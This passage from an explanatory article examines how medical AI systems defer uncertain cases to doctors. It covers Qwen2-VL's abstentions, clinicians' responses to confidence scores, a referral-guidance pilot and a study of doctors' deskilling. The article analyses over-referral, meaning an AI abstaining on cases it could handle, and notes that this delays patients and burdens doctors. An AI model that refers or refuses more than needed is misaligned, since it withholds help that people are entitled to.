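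Whether Qwen2-VL was too cautious depends on how it would have done on the 53 or so cases where it abstained. Answering them would have gained 28 points if it got 48 right, but lost 52 if it got only 32 right. A low number of wrong recommendations doesn't show whether a system refers too often, because a system that refers every patient makes none. To find that out, researchers also have to record and check the answers it would have given.

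Unnecessary referrals delay patients and take up doctors' time. Even with BICR and a 20% error limit, people would have to answer 654 of every 1,000 radiology questions. If there are more referrals than the available doctors can handle, each case gets less attention and *q*, the chance that the doctor is right, may fall.

### How clinicians respond

Referral also depends on whether doctors heed a system's uncertainty. In the breast cancer experiment described earlier, participants responded to low confidence scores but not noticeably to high ones. MIT News cites earlier studies in which intensive-care physicians deferred to systems they considered reliable, even against their own intuition, and doctors and patients more readily accepted wrong advice when it seemed authoritative. These findings suggest that the general impression a system makes may matter as much as the confidence score given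 with each answer.

A system can also explain why a case is uncertain when it refers it. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) describes a system that reads medical reports and estimates the probability *p* that the patient has a disorder. It measures certainty as 2 × |p − 0.5|, so probabilities of 80% and 20% both give 0.6, and it refers the cases with the lowest values. With each referral, it gives the main reason the disorder might be present and the main reason it might not.

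Strong and colleagues tried this guidance with 20 biomedical researchers who were not specialists in spinal disorders. Each participant judged the 30 spinal MRI reports about which the model was least certain, roughly 5% of the test set. If the participant's answer differed from the model's, the guidance appeared and the participant could change the answer. Strong and colleagues conclude that the system is effective in practice, but the pilot is weak evidence about how doctors would do, since they would bring more knowledge to the reports. Participants also saw no guidance when they agreed with the model, so it could not correct mistakes that they and the model both made. Some of the benefit could also come from reading the report a second time, as with the clinicians who revised their diagnoses using ConfiDx.

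Long-term use of an AI system may change how well doctors handle the cases it refers to them. The Decoder describes a 2025 Polish observational study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 22.4%, compared with 28.4% before they began using AI. An observational study can't establish that the software caused the decline. If it did, and the same happens in diagnosis, doctors would become less likely to be right over time, and a hospital that kept its original referral threshold would be sending them cases they could no longer diagnose as well.
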